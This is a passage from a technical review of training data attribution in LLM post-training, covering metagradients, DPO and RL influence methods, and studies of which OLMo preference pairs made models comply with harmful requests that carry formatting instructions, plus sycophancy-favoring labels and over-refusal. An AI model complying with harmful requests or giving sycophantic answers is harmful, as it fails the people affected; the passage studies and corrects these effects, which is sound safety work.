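Overflow may not be the main obstacle for post-training. At the same growth rate, the 3,400 steps of OLMo 3 Instruct SFT would multiply the metagradient by 800,000 to 23 million, which single precision can hold. But the scores already failed to predict the results of retraining in the 400-step window, where growth at that rate would be less than eightfold. Post-training has some advantages, since it starts from a trained model and OLMo 3's batches of one million tokens are about four times as large as the largest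 in this experiment. It is unknown whether these advantages make up for a run 34 times as long as a 100-step window.

Dividing the SFT run into 34 windows wouldn't solve the problem. The scores for each window would measure how its examples affected the model at the end of that window, but not how training in later windows changed those effects. Adding up the 34 sets of scores would ignore these later changes, much as TracIn does when it adds up scores from separate checkpoints.

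### Different seeds give different rankings

A metagradient describes only one run. Lee and colleagues compared rankings of the same blocks across runs that differed in random seed, batch size or optimizer, and found correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. A ranking that predicts retraining almost perfectly within one run could therefore be useless for predicting which blocks would matter in another.

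Patterns across types of data were much more stable. The arithmetic examples came in four types, including full worked solutions and isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176. These two types consistently made up more than their share of the most influential blocks across windows. Both types were about equally common among the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so a high score for one block doesn't mean that its whole type helps. Lee and colleagues tested each type's effect by deleting it and retraining with three seeds. Without worked solutions, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after deleting the same number of random blocks. Without isolated facts, it solved 126. The worked solutions shared the format of the test, which may account for part of the difference.

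Brazilek and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. The advocates' edits filled the top ten in every run, but even the most consistent passage appeared there in only four of the five runs.

Comparisons of whole categories, such as safety refusals and ordinary chat, are therefore more likely to hold for a developer's next model than rankings of individual examples are.

### Smooth training and faithful reruns

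MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's importance weight changes the metagradient only slightly. Standard Adam breaks this requirement because the derivative of $\sqrt{v}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{v})$, which grows without limit as $v$ approaches zero, as it can for parameters that rarely receive a gradient. The usual fix is to replace $\sqrt{v}$ with $\sqrt{v+\varepsilon_{\text{root}}}$ for a small constant $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$.

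The constant has to be large enough to keep the scores finite but small enough that the model still learns. For a weight whose gradient stays near $10^{-4}$, $\varepsilon_{\text{root}} = 10^{-6}$ reduces Adam's steps to about a tenth of their normal size, and $10^{-4}$ reduces them to a hundredth. On the 86-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues got non-finite scores from a short window without the constant and an LDS of 0.96 with $10^{-6}$. With $10^{-4}$, the model no longer learned arithmetic in a full training run. Bergson also recommends larger batches, gradient clipping and attention to spikes in the training loss. Each of these measures changes the training run, so a researcher who needs them to attribute an OLMo model is attributing a modified version of it, and should first check that this version behaves like the original.

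Even an unmodified rerun depends on settings that are easy to get wrong. Lambert and colleagues chose a summed loss for Tülu 3, whose recipe OLMo 2 follows, but Banaei and colleagues list an averaged SFT loss in their rerun of the OLMo 2 1B recipe. They average it over each micro-batch, the small group of examples that a GPU processes at once. Summing and averaging weight short and long responses differently, so an investigator who used the wrong method would misjudge the kind of short example that teaches refusals.

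The configuration file isn't always reliable either. Banaei and colleagues report that one small penalty in the mid-training loss was ten times as strong as configured. They also post-trained their own comparison model instead of using Ai2's released Instruct model, so that both models were post-trained under the same conditions. Their reruns used 16-bit arithmetic for most calculations, while the MAGIC tests by Lee and colleagues and by Brazilek and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic. Switching precision for the replay would therefore be another departure from the original run.

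None of these studies measures influence by differentiating through a complete Tülu or OLMo post-training run. Deng et al. came closest in the data they used, applying AdamW-influence to select Tülu 3 examples while fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B. They found that estimating effects only a few steps ahead often worked at least as well as estimating them at the end of training. Zhang et al. and Banaei et al. repeated full OLMo post-training recipes, but to study whether training data can be detected.

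A first attempt would take a manageable amount of compute. At the speed Ai2 reports for pretraining, the SFT run of OLMo 3 7B Instruct takes about 120 GPU-hours, so one replay would take roughly 370 to 610 GPU-hours. Checking the result would take far more. Lee and colleagues retrained 48 times to validate each of their main windows, and 48 complete SFT runs would take about 5,900 GPU-hours.

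## How does attribution change for preference pairs and reinforcement learning?

Training on an SFT example makes its response more probable. A preference pair has two responses, and DPO trains the model on the difference between them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses it trains on, so removing one piece of training data can change the responses it later writes and trains on.

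### The gradient of a preference pair

For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, define the margin

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

It measures how much more the model favors the chosen response than the reference model does. The pair's DPO loss is $\ell = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the reference model stays fixed during training, so the chain rule gives

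$$\nabla\ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big].$$

The bracket, or contrast, is the direction that raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ sets how strongly the pair pushes the model in that direction. One line of the appendix derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) has the opposite sign inside $\sigma$, which would give the most weight to the pairs the model already separates best.

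With $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are:

| Margin $\Delta$ | $\beta\Delta$ | Weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.02 |

*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that DPO makes stronger updates for pairs with low margins. These can include mislabeled pairs. If most of the data pushes against a wrong label, the pair's margin stays low or negative, so the pair keeps a high weight.

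The weight also depends on when a researcher measures it. Every pair starts DPO with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. If the model trains on a pair in the first batch and the pair's margin reaches 20 by the end of the run, its weight at the final checkpoint is 0.12, about a quarter of its weight in that batch. Scores from the final checkpoint therefore understate the influence of pairs that the model learned well.

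### A pair teaches the difference between its responses

One small training step on a pair changes a behavior measure $\phi$ by about

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla\phi\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla\phi\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big].$$

Suppose $\phi$ is the log-probability of a refusal. A pair of a good refusal and a slightly clumsy one might have dot products of 5 and 4.8, a difference of 0.2. A pair about writing style might have dot products of 0.5 and −0.5, a difference of 1. If the two pairs have equal weights, the style pair increases $\phi$ five times as much, even though neither of its responses is a refusal.

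A preference pair can also train behaviors it wasn't meant to train. Suppose the chosen response to a phishing request is a 50-token refusal in plain prose, and the rejected response is a 500-token email with headings and bullet points. Training on this pair favors refusals, but also short answers and plain formatting. If thousands of safety pairs share this pattern, the model may start giving shorter answers to harmless questions too. Conversely, pairs that favor detailed answers can make refusals less likely, because refusals are usually short.

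If both responses in a pair begin with "I'm sorry, but", the gradients of those tokens are identical and cancel in the standard loss. They don't fully cancel in the length-normalized loss of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, which multiplies each response's gradient by $\beta$ divided by its length. With $\beta = 5$, this factor is 0.1 for a 50-token chosen response and 0.01 for a 500-token rejected response. The shared apology then has a net factor of 0.09, so training makes it more probable. An attribution method that uses the standard gradient for these models would miss this effect.

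Swapping a pair's labels reverses the contrast and changes $\Delta$ to $-\Delta$, while removing the pair only deletes its contribution. The weights before and after the swap, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ and $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, add up to 1, so for a given state of the model, a swap changes the gradient by $\beta$ times the contrast at any margin. Removal changes it by only $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ times the contrast. With $\beta = 0.1$, a swap has twice the effect of removal at a margin of 0 and more than eight times the effect at a margin of 20. A score that predicts the effect of removal therefore can't predict the effect of a swap without taking the margin into account.

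### Influence scores on preference data

Before DPO, developers usually trained a reward model on preference pairs, a language model that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the assistant's scores. The reward model's loss is $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$. As in DPO, the gradient of this loss is a weighted contrast, but between the gradients of the two scores instead of the two log-probabilities. Studies of reward models are therefore relevant to DPO, although they measure how a model scores responses, not how an assistant behaves.

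In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence functions can find labels that reward length or sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer responses. In a separate experiment, they flipped 4.17% to favor more sycophantic ones. They then trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B and scored each pair by its estimated effect on validation loss. The chosen responses in the validation set were helpful and concise in the length experiment, and helpful and not sycophantic in the other.

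The influence scores ranked a flipped pair above an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for sycophancy. Other scoring methods, such as distance from the validation examples, did so about 60% of the time. At the same false alarm rate, influence functions also detected 5.3 percentage points more of the flipped pairs than GPT-4o for length and 14.8 points more for sycophancy.

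The validation set largely determines what such a search finds. Fifty suitable pairs were enough for accurate detection, but detection fell to 62% when Min and colleagues used validation pairs from a different dataset. They also searched the original data, which had no planted errors. Human annotators judged 47 of the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores to be mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. When Min and colleagues flipped the labels of harmful pairs and retrained, the reward models became more accurate on the concise and less sycophantic validation sets. This confirms that the labels mattered to the reward model, but the test favors the method because they had used those same sets to select the pairs.

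The evidence from pruning is weaker. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from OpenAI's TL;DR dataset. To save compute, they left out the original posts, so the model had to judge each summary without its source. They scored the training pairs against 100 validation pairs, removed the training pairs that scored as most harmful, and retrained the model.

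Removing 10% of the data raised accuracy by 1.5% compared with training on all of it. The gain wasn't statistically significant, and the size of the test set alone (1,000 pairs) gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. At that level of removal, influence functions beat both random removal and plain gradient similarity. But gradient similarity was better at finding helpful pairs. Removing the 30% it ranked as most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence functions ranked as most helpful left it at about 56%. The two methods largely agreed on which pairs were worst but hardly at all on which were best. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters more for harmful examples, but one small dataset isn't enough evidence to establish that.

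For DPO, the highest-scoring pairs may not be the best to train on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, trained two small models on 5,000 pairs and scored each pair by gradient similarity to 3,000 validation pairs. They then split the data into thirds by score and continued DPO on each third separately. The lowest third made the models worse at telling chosen from rejected responses in 300 test pairs. The middle third improved them steadily. With the highest third, the average margin kept growing, but the test loss fell and then rose.

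This can happen because a few very large margins raise the average without reducing the loss much. Suppose ten test pairs all have $\beta\Delta = 1$, which gives an average loss of 0.31. If one rises to 20 and the other nine fall to 0, the average margin and the average loss both double. The models had learned a narrow set of preferences too strongly. A researcher trying to explain a habit may still care most about the highest-ranked pairs, since pairs can be bad training data because they change the model a lot.

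Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that a pair can help one model and harm another. A ranking of pairs for OLMo 2 7B may therefore not apply to the 32B model, even where their preference data overlap. Computing influence scores for 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours on one GPU for a 1-billion-parameter model. The model's own margins took minutes to compute, and their correlation with the influence scores was as high as 0.67. The correlation is probably positive because pairs with large margins tend to agree with the rest of the data, even though a large margin reduces a pair's weight.

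### How an SFT example reaches the final model

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) made an early attempt to attribute behavior across a post-training pipeline. They scored each stage separately with DataInf, an approximate influence function, using the SFT loss for SFT and the DPO loss for DPO. For runs with reinforcement learning, they scored the data against the reward model because they concluded that they couldn't attribute that stage directly on the language model. They checked the scores against benchmark trends and their own intuition about selected examples, neither of which tests what happens after retraining. Scoring each stage separately also misses how one stage changes the effects of another.

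An SFT example affects a DPO-trained model in two ways, because DPO uses the SFT model both as its starting point and as its reference. Let $w_i$ be the importance weight of SFT example $i$, and let $\theta_S$ and $\theta_D$ be the model's weights after SFT and after DPO. If the function $D$ stands for the DPO run, then $\theta_D = D(\theta_{\text{start}}, \theta_{\text{ref}})$, where both inputs equal $\theta_S$. The chain rule gives

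$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_i} = \nabla\phi(\theta_D)^\top\left[\frac{\partial D}{\partial\theta_{\text{start}}} + \frac{\partial D}{\partial\theta_{\text{ref}}}\right]\frac{d\theta_S}{dw_i}.$$

Scores from the DPO stage alone cover only the preference pairs, not the SFT examples. SFT examples can be scored at the SFT checkpoint, but those scores don't account for how DPO changed the examples' effects.

To follow the two paths step by step, suppose that removing an SFT example changes $\theta_S$ by $\delta_0$. With plain gradient descent, the difference between the two DPO runs evolves as

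$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta_t\big(H_t\,\delta_t + R_t\,\delta_0\big).$$

The Hessian $H_t$ describes how the DPO gradient changes with the model's current weights, and $R_t$ describes how it changes with the reference model's weights. If $c_t$ is a pair's contrast at step $t$ and $c_0$ its contrast in the reference model, then

$$R_t = -\beta^2\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,c_t c_0^\top.$$

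The Hessian contains almost the same term with a plus sign and $c_t$ in place of $c_0$. At the first step, $c_t = c_0$ and $\delta_t = \delta_0$, so the two terms cancel exactly.

For example, suppose a group of SFT examples raises the log-probability of a chosen response by 20 relative to the rejected one. DPO starts from this model and also uses it as the reference, so the margin is still 0 and the pair has a weight of 0.5. A calculation that changed the starting weights but not the reference would give a margin of 20 and, with $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.12. It would wrongly count the increase from SFT as progress made during DPO, and so underestimate how strongly DPO initially trains on the pair.

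REPLAY, the algorithm behind MAGIC, could follow both paths in one backward pass. As it moved back through DPO, it would also sum the measure's sensitivity to the reference weights. When it reached the start of DPO, it would add this total to the sensitivity to the starting weights and continue back through SFT. If reinforcement learning follows DPO, the backward pass would have to begin in the reinforcement learning stage.

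Influence functions offer a less expensive but rougher approach. Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, traced a fine-tuned model's predictions back to its pretraining data, and Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, extended the approach to larger models with EK-FAC. The method treats fine-tuning as if it minimized its own loss plus a penalty, $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{start}}\rVert^2$, for moving away from the starting weights. Up to sign, the score is then

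$$\alpha\,\nabla\phi(\theta_{\text{final}})^\top\,(H_{\text{later}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{earlier}}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_{\text{start}}).$$

The published formula omits the constant $\alpha$ at the front, but this doesn't affect the ranking. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the later stage has a curvature of 4 along some direction, one fifth of an earlier change in that direction survives. In directions where the later stage has no curvature, the whole change survives.

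Bao and colleagues tested the method on BLOOMZ, a 560-million-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The method was better than single-stage influence functions at finding the sentences that state a given fact, but only with weak damping. This experiment tested retrieval of relevant text and involved no retraining. The formula also accounts only for the starting weights, so applying it to DPO would require another term for the reference model. That term matters because, if DPO trained to a unique minimum, the starting weights would have no effect, and an SFT example could influence the result only through the reference model.

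*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also argues that ordinary influence functions don't account for multi-stage training. Its method, SOURCE, approximates differentiation through the training steps with a formula similar to an influence function, and predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods did.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder

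SFT and DPO use a fixed list of examples. In reinforcement learning, each batch of answers changes the model, which then writes the next batch, as *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains. Removing a prompt therefore removes the model's answers to it and changes its later answers to other prompts.

Suppose a coding problem teaches an OLMo 3 model to check for empty inputs. Later, two of the model's eight answers to a second problem pass, so it learns from that problem too. Without the first problem, all eight answers might fail, and training would discard the group. In that case, removing the first problem would also remove the effect of the second, even though the second is still in the dataset.

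Hu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by attributing one round at a time. They studied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that alternates between collecting answers and updating the model on them. The data is fixed within a round, so they could score each record by the dot product between its gradient and the gradient of a target, such as expected reward. In many of the most harmful records from a simple navigation game, the algorithm had rewarded a bad move or penalized a good one because it misestimated the move's value. They acknowledge that these scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning, since they don't include effects on later rounds.

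Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, estimate those later effects. Their method follows a removed sample's effect on the weights through every subsequent update and adds a term for its effect on the data. In slightly simplified notation, the difference between the runs in a later round evolves as

$$\delta_{j+1} = (I-\eta H_j)\,\delta_j \;-\; \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x}\nabla\ell(x)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(x)\cdot\delta_{\text{round}}\big).$$

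Here $b$ is the batch size and $\delta_{\text{round}}$ is the difference at the start of the round, when the model collects its data. The product in parentheses estimates how much the removal changes the log-probability of each sample $x$. If the removal makes an answer 2% less likely, that answer's gradient counts 2% less. This calculation can reweight only the answers the model wrote. If all eight of its answers to a problem failed, the calculation can't detect that a different training history would have produced a correct one.

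Liu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots by removing random subsets of the data, retraining and collecting new data with the changed model:

| Method | LDS, Ant | LDS, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the data term | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Full RL-IF | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Accounting for later updates clearly helped, but also including changes in the data made almost no difference. The test covered only two consecutive rounds, however, so a removed sample could affect at most one later round of data collection. Over a longer training run, small changes in the data could build up. Liu and colleagues prove that the data term stays relatively small under certain conditions, including a falling learning rate, but say that this need not hold in general. Even the best scores were far below the 0.97 that MAGIC reached in instruction tuning.

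Short-term and long-term effects can also have opposite signs. In a simulated moon landing, Liu and colleagues found samples that looked harmful within one round but improved the final result because they helped stabilize the lander. Training a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to produce less toxic text was more than three times as fast when the data was filtered by longer-term influence as it was with standard PPO. This shows that influence scores are useful for choosing data, but not that they correctly explain the finished model's toxicity.

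### What I-PPO attributes

Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, applied single-round attribution to language models that learn to reason. Their method, I-PPO, scores each episode, meaning a prompt together with one answer from the model and its rewards. In each round, it works as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to each of 64 questions, which gives 512 episodes.
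2. I-PPO computes the SFT gradient on a validation set of worked solutions, using the model's current weights.
3. It scores each episode by the dot product between that gradient and the episode's PPO gradient.
4. It discards episodes with negative scores and weights the others in proportion to their scores.

Shu and colleagues trained five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. I-PPO did significantly better in 36 of 45 comparisons. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B answered 68.3% correctly with I-PPO, up from 55.7% with ordinary PPO. Discarding a random half of the episodes gave worse results than I-PPO, so the gain didn't come just from training on less data. But some of it may come from extra supervision, because I-PPO uses the worked solutions to choose episodes and ordinary PPO doesn't use them at all.

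The scores also reflected more than whether an answer was correct. Among episodes with correct answers, those with negative scores more often contained faulty steps or skipped essential ones, according to GPT-4o. Its labels matched human judgments in 93 of 100 cases.

I-PPO therefore estimates whether an episode's next update would make the model more likely to produce the worked solutions. It doesn't estimate how the finished model would differ without that episode, because it doesn't account for how removing the episode would change the answers the model writes afterwards. It also doesn't assign credit to prompts across the whole run or to examples from SFT and DPO. Shu and colleagues studied reasoning, so their results don't identify which episodes produce refusals or sycophancy.

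For an OLMo model, the most direct test would be to repeat the reinforcement learning stage without a category of prompts and let the model write new answers throughout. The test could use three runs without the category, three with it, and three with an equal number of random prompts removed instead. At about 6,700 GPU-hours per run for OLMo 3 7B Think, these nine runs would take about 60,000 GPU-hours.

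## Which preference pairs made OLMo models less likely to refuse?

Preference data stays fixed during training, unlike the answers a model writes in reinforcement learning, so researchers can edit the data and repeat the run. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire did this with OLMo 2 7B, which refused certain harmful requests after SFT but complied with them after DPO. They ranked its 378,000 preference pairs three ways, edited the pairs at the top of each ranking, and retrained the model. Removing the 30,000 pairs that their activation probe ranked highest cut harmful compliance by 63%.

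### The behavior in OLMo 2

Both the SFT and DPO checkpoints refuse these requests when they come without a formatting instruction, such as a word limit or a required tone. When an instruction is added, the DPO checkpoint often complies, while the SFT checkpoint still refuses. For one request, the DPO checkpoint never complied in 100 samples, but adding a word limit raised its compliance to 95%. The SFT checkpoint never complied with either version.

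Xiao and Aranguri noticed the pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, and took 120 test prompts from it. The DPO model also became more compliant on a separate set of more naturally worded prompts, and the effect was stronger in OLMo 2 32B.

The way Ai2 labeled the data may explain this. GPT-4o rated responses for instruction-following but not for harmlessness, so a harmful answer that kept to a word limit could outscore a refusal.

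### Three ways to rank the pairs

To rank the pairs, Xiao and Aranguri needed clear examples of the behavior. They had Grok 4, a language model from xAI, write 8,000 harmful requests, and they attached one to three formatting instructions to each. They then sampled 100 answers from each checkpoint, with and without the instructions, and had GPT-5-mini score every answer for toxicity. They kept the 150 requests for which the DPO model gave toxic answers when the instructions were present and every other combination of checkpoint and prompt scored zero.

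The first ranking uses an activation probe, much like the projection scores that *Concept Influence* derives from influence functions. Let $a(x,y)$ be the SFT model's activations at layer 20, averaged over the response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probe $\mathbf{v}$ is the average difference between the two checkpoints' answers, and each preference pair $j$ gets a score for how closely its own difference points the same way:

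$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\big[a(x_i,y_i^{\text{DPO}}) - a(x_i,y_i^{\text{SFT}})\big], \qquad \text{score}_j = \cos\big(\mathbf{v},\; a(x_j,y_j^+) - a(x_j,y_j^-)\big).$$

All the activations come from the SFT model, so scoring a pair requires no gradients. As a check, Xiao and Aranguri added $\mathbf{v}$ to the SFT model's activations while it generated responses. The model began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but hardly ever complied with the same requests without one.

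In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response contains crude or sexual comedy, or mocks a public figure, and the rejected response refuses. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies. In one of the bottom five, the chosen response declines to write a sarcastic review of a children's television show, which is an over-refusal. The probe therefore seems to separate compliance from refusal more than harmful from harmless, and removing its top pairs could also remove some that discourage over-refusal.

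For the second ranking, GPT-5-mini scored both responses in each pair for toxicity from 0 to 100, and Xiao and Aranguri sorted the pairs by the difference. They also tried scoring both toxicity and instruction-following, but this didn't find more useful pairs. That result doesn't support the explanation based on GPT-4o's ratings, though it doesn't rule it out.

The third ranking adapts LESS, the gradient method, to preference pairs. Xiao and Aranguri trained a rank-128 LoRA for four epochs on a random 5% of the pairs, then computed the gradient of each pair's DPO loss at several checkpoints. They used the same 150 requests as the query set, each with a harmful response marked as chosen and a harmless one as rejected. A training pair scores highly if its gradient aligns with the gradients of these 150 pairs.

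| Ranking | Examples of the behavior it needs | Cost of ranking all the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 150 prompts with both checkpoints' answers | 12 H100-hours, about $30 |
| LLM judge | None | $500 in API fees |
| LESS for DPO | 150 query pairs | 128 H100-hours, about $320 |

The probe's cost excludes the search for examples. Sampling 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests, in two versions and from two checkpoints, gives 3.2 million answers for GPT-5-mini to score, compared with 756,000 responses in the judge ranking. At the same price per response, scoring them would cost about $2,100, not counting the compute to generate them. LESS needs these examples too, but the judge doesn't. The probe is by far the cheapest method once the examples exist, but the judge may be the cheapest when nobody has collected them yet.

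### What happened after retraining

Xiao and Aranguri repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint after removing the top 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 pairs in each ranking. They compared the results with a model retrained on all the data and with models retrained after removing the same number of pairs at random. The probe reduced harmful compliance the most when 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, were removed. When only 3,000 were removed, the judge and the gradient method both reduced it more than the probe did. So the probe was better at finding a large group of pairs that together produced much of the behavior, while the other two methods were better at finding the few thousand with the most effect.

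Swapping the chosen and rejected labels of the probe's top 30,000 pairs cut the behavior by 78%. Both tests used the same pairs, so the gap between 63% and 78% comes from the type of edit, not the ranking. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also varies the edit while keeping the selection fixed, using supervised examples for OLMo 2 1B. It selects 1,600 of 64,000 examples and compares deleting them, doubling their weight and rewriting their responses.

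The edits had small side effects. Removing pairs didn't noticeably change mathematics or instruction-following scores, while swapping labels slightly lowered the mathematics score on GSM8K. According to the main text, removing pairs didn't worsen over-refusal, but according to the appendix, both edits slightly increased it. One would expect this increase from a probe that also responds to harmless compliance.

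The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing all data written by four of the 20 language models that generated the responses. To select the four, Xiao and Aranguri counted how often each model's chosen responses appeared in the top 3,000 pairs of a ranking. They did this with four rankings and got four different sets. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 difference vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity.

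This intervention is much less precise than removing 30,000 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri dropped every pair in which either response came from one of the four models. If all 20 models appeared equally often, that would be about 37% of the data, or 139,000 pairs. DPO would then be more than a third shorter, which could itself reduce the compliance, since the compliance developed during DPO. Removing the pairs from four randomly chosen models would show how much of the 84% depends on which models were removed.

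### Was this a fair test of gradient methods?

The 5% warm-up follows normal practice for LESS. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) used a warm-up of four epochs on 13,534 of about 270,000 examples. *LESSER* (2026) provides evidence that LESS rankings predict the effects of supervised training. It ranked about 197,000 instruction examples, fine-tuned separate models on samples from different parts of the ranking, and found that higher-scoring examples generally reduced the loss on the query set more.

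It is less clear that the same recipe suits DPO. The warm-up used about 18,900 pairs, and the method works best if that short run passes through stages similar to those of the full run. If the LoRA model still refuses the 150 requests after its warm-up, its gradients would come from before the behavior developed. Measuring the model's compliance at that point would be a simple way to check. Computing gradients at checkpoints from the actual DPO run would be a stronger test, and researchers can reproduce that run with the published data and code.

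Another problem is that cosine similarity divides by the gradient's length, which removes the DPO weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ except for its interaction with Adam's saved averages. A pair whose gradient is still large can then get nearly the same score as one whose gradient has shrunk almost to zero.

The choice of weights may matter too. The original LESS placed LoRA matrices only in the attention blocks of Llama 2. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) also put them in the multilayer perceptron blocks of several newer models, following later advice on LoRA training. LESS also uses no curvature and doesn't follow an example's effect through later updates, so its result is weak evidence of how the gradient methods EK-FAC and MAGIC would do on the same data.

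The probe and LESS use the same 150 requests, so the query set gives neither an obvious advantage. But gradient methods may be more sensitive to the source of the responses. Jiao and colleagues found in their tests that these methods failed when the queries were a model's own unsafe answers. If LESS's query responses came from the OLMo checkpoints, as the probe's did, LESS could have had the same difficulty.

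How the queries were combined also mattered. With the same 150 examples, using the highest similarity instead of the average picked the most effective set of models to remove. Standard LESS averages query gradients within a task, whereas *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* treats them individually. Trying both versions of LESS on the OLMo 2 pairs would show whether averaging caused it to miss some of the relevant data.

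The probe had a small advantage because Xiao and Aranguri chose its layer partly by testing on the same 120 prompts that they later used to evaluate the retrained models. They tested layers 16 to 26 and chose layer 20 partly because adding the probe there changed the SFT model's answers most. Choosing among eleven layers probably didn't inflate the result much, but using separate prompts would have avoided this advantage. They also tested whether the fixes worked with other formatting instructions, but on only ten prompts.

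The comparison is good evidence that the probe worked well for this behavior, but not that probes are generally better than gradients or judges. On Rosser and Lee's mixture of harmful and harmless data, a language-model judge did best and a probe came second.

### Predicting changes before training

The three rankings start from a behavior that someone has already noticed. To look for unnoticed behaviors, Xiao and Aranguri compared the two checkpoints' answers to random user prompts, matched the differences to preference pairs, and grouped similar results. Two of the groups contained harmful requests that only the DPO model answered. The matching pairs rewarded compliance in one group and refusal in the other, where the model had learned to comply anyway. Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that this method alone would have found the effect of formatting instructions.

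Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* goes further by looking for likely changes before DPO begins. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe the method in full. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on OLMo 3's SFT data, Dolci, and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. They then used the autoencoder's features to analyze the roughly 260,000 Dolci preference pairs:

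1. Group features that tend to be active together, such as those that respond to refusals.
2. Sort the preference pairs into clusters according to which feature groups appear in either response, without regard to which response was chosen.
3. For each feature in group $m$ and each pair $i$, record +1 if the feature appears only in the chosen response, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The average over the group is $u_{i,m}$.
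4. Compare the average score $\bar u_m$ inside a cluster $B_k$ with the average elsewhere:

$$\text{difference} = \bar u_m(\text{pairs in } B_k) - \bar u_m(\text{all other pairs}).$$

5. Keep only the effects that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

For example, if the refusal score averages −0.3 among requests for violent fiction and 0.1 elsewhere, the difference is −0.4, and the method predicts that DPO will make the model refuse such requests less often. Subtracting the average elsewhere helps remove general tendencies, such as chosen responses being longer and activating more features of every kind. A second version groups the pairs by features of their prompts, which can reveal changes limited to one kind of request.

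Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and compared the model's answers to Dolci prompts before and after. The first version's predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.9 with the actual changes in the features, and the prompt-based version's had 0.58. Many of the prompt clusters contain only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, so their effects are harder to predict. These results confirm that the dataset as a whole changes the features in roughly the predicted way, but confirming that a particular cluster caused a change requires retraining without it.

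The method found Dolci pairs that reward complying with harmful requests, and DPO did reduce refusals of such requests. This held for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B, although the 70B model used Tülu 3's preference data. DPO also reduced refusals of harmless requests, so some of the loss of safeguards may be part of a general shift away from refusing.

### Which fixes worked?

Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the change, including removing pairs, changing the model's activations during training, and reward shaping. Reward shaping replaces the reward $r$ with

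$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,s(x,y),$$

where $s$ measures an unwanted concept and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Reversing the sign strengthens a concept that the developer wants, such as refusing harmful requests. This was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests across the four models without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

Reward shaping is a useful fix but a weak test of whether the suspected pairs reduced refusals, because it leaves those pairs in the data and a large enough $\lambda$ can add more refusals than they removed. Removing the pairs is a more direct test, and its results were less consistent. The comparison across models doesn't fully support Goodfire's summary, which describes a model that correctly refuses once the faulty data is gone.

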